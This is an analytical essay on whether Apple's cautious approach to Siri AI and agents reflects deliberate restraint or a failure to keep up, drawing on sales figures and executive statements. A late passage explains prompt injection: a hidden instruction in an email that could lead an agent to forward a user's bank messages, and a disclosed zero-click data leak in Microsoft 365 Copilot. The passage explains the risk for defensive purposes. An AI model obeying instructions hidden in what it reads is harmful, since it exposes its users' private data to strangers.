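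Several things still tie agents to phones. An agent that spends money has to verify who is asking, and a phone can check a face before it approves a payment. Much of the information an agent would need is already on the phone. AI companies also find most of their customers on devices that other companies make. Parekh puts ChatGPT at about 1.2 billion weekly users and Apple at 2.5 billion active devices, and OpenAI needs to keep its place on those devices.

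How long this advantage lasts depends partly on regulators. In *Apple's Greg JOZ Joswiak talks the new Siri AI*, Joswiak complained to Long that the European Commission wanted Apple to open personal context to any developer or virtual assistant, without safeguards. His privacy objection is reasonable, but Apple also has a commercial reason to resist, because the same access would let a rival's agent do on an iPhone what only Siri AI can do now. Apple is also being cautious about what its own agents may do, which gives its rivals more time.

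### What the sales figures can show

Investors have not settled on a view. On Ternus's second day, Duprey (2026) wrote in *Apple Begins the John Ternus Era* that every rival was betting on software and AI to make hardware irrelevant. Duprey left open whether Apple's obsession with devices was "a fortress or a trap".

Gene Munster, the analyst who gave the old Siri an F in 2025, now argues in MacDailyNews' *Apple likely still has two-plus years to get Siri AI right* (2026) that Apple is the company most likely to win in consumer AI because it has the user's personal context. He expects Siri AI to be "a home run" that drives upgrades and gains in market share, provided Apple delivers what it demonstrated. He also thinks Apple has two years or more to get it right because no competitor yet offers anything as compelling, although Google had introduced Personal Intelligence five months earlier.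 Apple's shares fell as much as 4.9% on the day of the announcement, which MacDailyNews blames on vague release dates.

By contrast, Kuo's report on an OpenAI phone described OpenAI as set to redefine smartphones. That would mean another company is about to lead a change in the product category Apple depends on.

Apple's sales seem to support Munster. In the last three months of 2025, its revenue rose 16% to $143.8 billion, and iPhone revenue rose 23% to a record $85.3 billion. Those iPhones all came with the old Siri. MacDailyNews naturally concludes that personalised AI isn't yet important enough to hurt sales.

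This is good evidence that a poor assistant had not driven customers away by then, but weak evidence about what they will do next, because people keep a phone for years and replace it out of habit. Sales can stay strong long after a better product appears. BlackBerry's maker grew its revenue from about $3 billion in the financial year that ended just after Apple unveiled the iPhone to nearly $20 billion four years later, and its decline began only after that.

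Apple's sales figures are also of little use in judging Siri AI so far. The company's latest financial year ended on 26 September 2026, 12 days after it released the new assistant, so the results for that quarter include almost none of its effect. The next quarter's results will include sales of the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, which people may buy for the fold rather than for Siri AI.

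A comparison between countries would be more informative. Apple sells the same phones in the United States, where they have Siri AI, and in the European Union, where they launched without it. If Munster is right, iPhone sales should grow faster in the United States than in France or Germany, after allowing for how the markets usually differ. Apple's accounts aren't detailed enough for this comparison, because their "Europe" segment also includes India, the Middle East and Africa. The comparison would require a market research firm's figures for individual countries, preferably for several quarters.

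## Deliberate restraint or an explanation for being late

There are two possible explanations for Apple's approach to AI. One is that Apple's executives chose restraint because they decided that most people want a private assistant with limited powers, and left the rest to other companies. The other is that Apple tried to keep up with its rivals, fell behind, and found a flattering description for what it had. Sales figures may eventually show whether the approach succeeds commercially, but not why Apple took it.

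If Apple chose restraint, it probably set its limits before it ran into trouble, kept them once it could do more, and discussed them in private much as it does in public. If it was late, it probably set its limits after its failures, played down products it couldn't yet make, and released them soon after it could, while its executives worried privately about catching up. The most useful evidence is therefore anything Apple could build but refused to.

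### What Apple promised in 2024

When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 as AI "for the rest of us", it promised writing and image tools and a much better Siri that would draw on personal context, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. Apple said the Siri improvements would arrive over the following year. Siri could also pass broader questions to ChatGPT.

Leaving those questions to OpenAI fits either explanation. Apple may have thought general chatbots were for other companies to build, or it may have had no model good enough to run one. A Bloomberg investigation in May 2025 supports both. One Apple executive told Bloomberg that Apple Intelligence "wasn't even an idea" before ChatGPT came out, which would make the project a reaction to a competitor. But John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, had reportedly told colleagues that customers didn't want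 tools like ChatGPT. If so, at least one senior executive believed in restraint before Apple had any delay to excuse, and that belief may have helped cause the delay.

Apple marketed the iPhone 16 that September as a phone built for Apple Intelligence. In one television advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asks Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplies it, though no iPhone on sale could do this.

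Some of what Apple did release was not ready either. Apple switched off its AI summaries for news apps in early 2025 after users found that they distorted headlines, according to a CNBC report quoted on a Wisconsin School of Business page. One summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Shortening notifications is a modest use of AI, so modest aims did not keep Apple from releasing something unreliable.

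### The postponement of March 2025

Apple's executives knew they had a problem before the public did. MacDailyNews' *The wake-up call* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's account of a private meeting in early 2025, where Apple's senior vice presidents, chief operating officer and finance chief met without Tim Cook to agree on a recommendation to him. Bloomberg called Apple Intelligence "a flop" and said the new Siri was close to being late. The executives discussed how much trouble Apple would be in without immediate changes. Cook and several people close to him had concluded that the company had serious cultural, structural and leadership problems with AI.

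This is the best evidence that Apple was late, because executives talking among themselves have little reason to present a failure as a strategy. But it comes from unnamed sources, and some of them may have wanted Giannandrea, who was in the room, to take the blame.

On 7 March 2025, Apple told the blogger John Gruber that the personal Siri features would take longer than it had expected. In a discussion of the news at TidBITS (2025), one reader who used Siri every day, including in the kitchen and the car, wanted it to look at a calendar and email and "make some sense of it". "Not all AI needs to be deep," the reader wrote. This reader closely matches the customer Joswiak later described, and wanted nearly the same features Apple had just postponed. Apple's lack of interest in superintelligence can't explain this delay, because Apple had never promised superintelligence.

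Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, explained the delay in interviews that June. He told Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal that Apple had the features working, but not reliably enough for an Apple product. He described two designs to Tom's Guide and TechRadar. Apple had the first running by its 2024 conference and expected to release it that December, or in the spring at the latest. After further work, the engineers concluded that it would never be good enough and moved to the second.

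According to Bloomberg, Federighi gave staff a more technical explanation in August. Apple had tried to merge two systems, an older one for commands such as setting a timer and a newer one built on a large language model. Many requests need both. For example, "Wake me an hour before Anna's train" requires the language model to find the train time in a message and the older system to set the alarm. If the time is changed or lost between the two, the alarm will be set wrong or not at all.

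Robby Walker, who then managed part of the Siri team, reportedly told colleagues in March that the features worked between two-thirds and 80% of the time. An assistant with that record could easily waste more time than it saves, so Apple was right not to release it. But any competent company would hold back software that failed so often, and Apple had already spent six months using these features to sell phones.

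In March 2025, customers filed a proposed class action in federal court in San Jose accusing Apple of false advertising, saying people had bought iPhones for features that did not exist. In June, shareholders also sued, claiming that Apple had understated how long the new Siri would take and that the delay had hurt iPhone sales and the share price.

Stuff recalls a more serious accusation, that Apple had demonstrated features that were only concepts. Federighi and Joswiak denied this in the 2025 interviews, saying the 2024 demonstration used real, working software. If they are right, Apple was overconfident rather than deceptive. Neither version fits the restraint explanation well, because in both Apple promised too much, and customers sued over it.

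### The race Apple said it wasn't in

Within two weeks of the postponement, Apple took Siri away from Giannandrea and gave it to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset and now reported to Federighi. At the June 2025 conference, Apple still gave no firm date for the new Siri. The Forrester analyst Dipanjan Chatterjee called the silence around it "deafening" (Fortune, 2025).

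In interviews that week, Federighi and Joswiak denied that Apple was in the chatbot race. Federighi said Apple had never set out to build a chatbot. He said it wanted to put AI into what people were already doing rather than send them to a separate chat. He also told Stern that there was no need to rush out the wrong product just to be first.

Apple didn't invent this position to cover the delay, since it had also shown no chatbot of its own in June 2024, when it still expected to deliver everything on time. But later reports make the denial less convincing. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple had formed a team to build a ChatGPT-like service for answering questions from the web. In September, it reported that Apple's staff were testing the new Siri through an internal app that looked much like ChatGPT. These reports suggest Apple was at least preparing to compete, though companies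 test many things they never sell.

Ruoming Pang, who ran the team behind Apple's foundation models, left for Meta in July 2025. In December, Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire and hired Amar Subramanya, an engineering executive who had worked at Google and Microsoft, to oversee its models and research. These changes are much better explained by Apple being late than by deliberate restraint, since a company that had planned to do less would have had little reason to take so much responsibility away from the executive in charge.

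### The chatbot that isn't called one

Apple presented Siri AI in June 2026, two years after it first promised most of what the assistant does. Rockwell explained the delay to the press that week, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. In remarks TechRadar also quotes, he said Apple had a working version in 2025, but it was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and fell short of what the team wanted. The team therefore tore Siri down and rebuilt it.

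Rockwell described a system that wasn't ambitious enough, whereas Federighi had described one a year earlier that wasn't reliable enough. Both may be true of the same software, but Rockwell's version makes the delay sound more like a choice. That choice would be to do more, which fits oddly with the idea that Apple was holding back deliberately.

The rebuilt assistant came with Apple's first dedicated Siri app. Fortune reported from the launch that people can go back and forth with it and get longer answers. Federighi still would not call it a chatbot. He told the press that Apple didn't see Siri as "an unintegrated place you go and chitchat", Tom's Guide reported. Tom's Guide itself suggested that some people might perceive the new app as a chatbot.

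In 2025 Federighi presented a separate place to chat as something Apple was avoiding, but in 2026 Apple released one, where people can hold long conversations and come back to them later. He is right that people can also reach Siri AI from whatever they are doing, and reviewers liked that most. Still, Apple played down the product while it had none and offered it once it had one, which is roughly what we would expect if Apple was late.

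*WWDC 2026* (2026), by the consultancy IDC, makes the usual case for Apple's timing, arguing that the company has rarely been first to a trend and prefers to wait until it can build a technology into its products. Cook had reminded staff in August 2025 that there were personal computers before the Mac and smartphones before the iPhone. The pattern is real, but in those cases Apple waited before announcing the product. It showed the iPhone in January 2007 and started selling it that June, whereas it kept customers waiting for two years after announcing the personal Siri.

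### The companion Apple won't make

Federighi and Joswiak appeared on Laurie Segall's podcast Mostly Human in the week of the 2026 conference. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak talk Siri AI and more* quotes Federighi's complaint that many chatbots focus on engagement and sycophancy. He said they might encourage someone to reveal personal things and use those to establish a connection. Apple designed Siri to do the opposite, and if anyone treats it as a romantic partner, "Siri's not up for that."

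Ternus took the same position in September. *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is 'Not Designed to Be Your Friend'* (Blake, 2026) quotes him as saying that the assistant will "kind of resist" any attempt to form a relationship with it. Apple had already put this into practice. Android Authority reported that Siri can abruptly end a conversation that crosses certain boundaries, and that some beta testers said it had locked them out of a thread after inappropriate requests.

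Apple could have offered an AI companion but chose not to. A companion doesn't have to find the right email or set an alarm, and it can get a fact wrong without making anyone miss a flight. Start-ups had been selling AI companions for years, using weaker models than Apple had by June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI added an animated one to Grok in July 2025. Apple's choice is the only decision in the record that fits restraint but not lateness.

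The decision is also fairly cheap. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and every extra hour of conversation adds to its server costs. In Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, only about 2% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Young people are more interested. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once, on a broad definition of the term. Apple is giving up some business among young people, though it may not want that business.

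A principle can be sincere even if it is easy to follow, and Apple has a particular reason for this one. An assistant that can search ten years of someone's messages, including those from a former partner, would have far more material for flattery than a chatbot that starts with no information about the user.

Deciding what counts as companionship is harder. A widower who tells Siri AI about his evening is not asking for a girlfriend, but an assistant that ends conversations abruptly could easily treat him as if he were.

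### Waiting for agents

Apple's limit on agents is less firm because Apple says it intends to remove it. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* reported on 3 November 2026 that Ternus wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once Apple can be sure that users truly understand the risks. The headline gives a different condition, that Apple can secure the tools. Engineers can test security, at least partly, but nobody has a good test for whether hundreds of millions of people understand a risk, so in practice Apple would decide when they did.

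Ternus probably made the remark on a call with analysts the day before. *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) CEO Ternus Privately Drives Siri Agent Push* (Prior, 2026) reports that he spoke on that call about Siri's design and suggested that it would expand gradually. The remark could also have come from Steven Levy's profile in Wired, published a few days earlier, but Blake's account of the profile includes only Ternus's general remarks on AI and nothing about agents. The account also quotes Joswiak as saying that "you can't teach" Ternus's feel for a good product.

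Requiring users to understand the risks is in tension with Ternus's hope that they won't have to think about whether they are using AI. That aim is fine for cleaning up a photo, but people can't weigh the risks of an agent if they don't know one is acting for them. Apple will therefore have to make its agents more noticeable than the rest of its AI.

The risks are serious, and personal context adds to them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, has warned against combining three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to text written by strangers, and a way to send information out. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in something they read. A stranger could therefore send an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank messages, and the agent might follow it.

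In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could have made Copilot leak company data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Siri AI already has access to private data and reads mail and web pages. If it could also send messages or fill in forms without asking, it would complete Willison's combination.

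Five days after AppleInsider's report, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg described a much less patient Ternus. According to the summary in Quintet's *Apple's New CEO Isn't Satisfied With Siri's AI Progress* (2026), Ternus had pressed Federighi in a private meeting to be more ambitious, and people familiar with the matter said Ternus was frustrated by Apple's caution while competitors released assistants that work independently. Rechsteiner's *Bericht: Ternus drängt Federighi zu mehr KI-Tempo* (2026) adds that Ternus told Federighi to "accelerate" the software plans and move quickly beyond obligatory improvements to Siri. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) describes the aim as an assistant that handles ongoing tasks, remembers what the user wants and keeps working without a new command at each step. Gurman thinks the change could begin in 2027.

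Ternus's public and private positions are compatible, because a chief executive can hurry the engineers and still hold back the product until it is safe. But the reported complaint was about caution, which suggests Ternus sees some of Apple's restraint as a problem to fix.

Federighi seems to be the one defending that restraint. Rechsteiner reports that Federighi worries about privacy and security, and about what AI will do to society and jobs. He had raised similar concerns in public on Mostly Human, where he compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which displaced many people over some 80 years, and said that this change was happening much faster. He added that engineers in his organisation were asking whether skills they had spent decades learning would still be useful. Since his reported private doubts match his public ones, they are probably sincere.

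In June, though, Gurman described Federighi "getting religion on AI" as part of a turning point for Apple, and by November he was portraying Federighi as the sceptic holding it up. Perhaps Federighi is enthusiastic about AI but wary of agents. Some employees also dislike how he manages, and Rechsteiner reports the complaint that he argues until the other side gives up, so the description of him as a sceptic may partly come from his critics.

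The next features don't show whether Apple is deliberately holding back or is simply late. Quintet lists organising Safari tabs, editing messages and carrying out several actions in Photos, with support in Apple's own apps possibly arriving in December and deeper links to other companies' apps in the spring. Most of these actions are easy to reverse, since a user can reopen a tab or restore a photo. A careful company would therefore start with them, but a company that couldn't yet do anything harder would too.

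Commercial pressure on Apple is growing. Gene Munster, who in June thought Apple had at least two years to get Siri AI right, now calls personalised agents "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem", in a note Prior quotes. He estimates that about 20 million people use such agents and that the number could reach a billion within a few years. The current figure is less than 2% of ChatGPT's weekly user count, so waiting has probably harmed Apple little so far. If Munster's forecast is even half right, Apple will soon have a strong incentive to decide that its users understand the risks.

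### Late, and perhaps right to wait

Apple's motives matter less to its customers than whether waiting benefits them. *I'm glad Apple isn't hyping up agentic AI (yet)* (Hardawar, 2026), an Engadget opinion piece published three days after Apple presented Siri AI, welcomed the company's focus on features people could use. That argument holds even if Apple had no agents to hype, because a company that falls behind through bad management can still spare its customers a dangerous product.

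The argument for restraint is strongest for agents, given the autonomous hacks earlier in 2026 and the unsolved problem of hidden instructions, and much weaker for the personal Siri. Withholding an assistant that failed at least one time in five was better than releasing it, but people who bought an iPhone 16 for its promised Siri features would have been better off if Apple had never advertised them. People who often lose track of appointments also went two years without a useful tool. A critical article in Fast Company Middle East calls Siri AI a starting point and expresses doubt that the market can wait another three or four years for Apple to build AI into everything.

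Waiting also depends on other people using agents first. If Apple holds back until the risks are well understood, early users of products such as Meta's Muse will mostly be the ones who discover them. Many will be the enthusiasts Joswiak seemed to have in mind when he spoke of a "lunatic fringe". Apple may be able to offer everyday people a safer agent because these early users put up with worse ones.

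But Apple's caution protects only customers who wait for Apple's agent. An iPhone owner can already connect another company's agent to a Gmail account and take most of the same risks. If Siri becomes an agent in 2027, Apple's customers will have gained very little by waiting unless it resists hidden instructions better than rival agents do.
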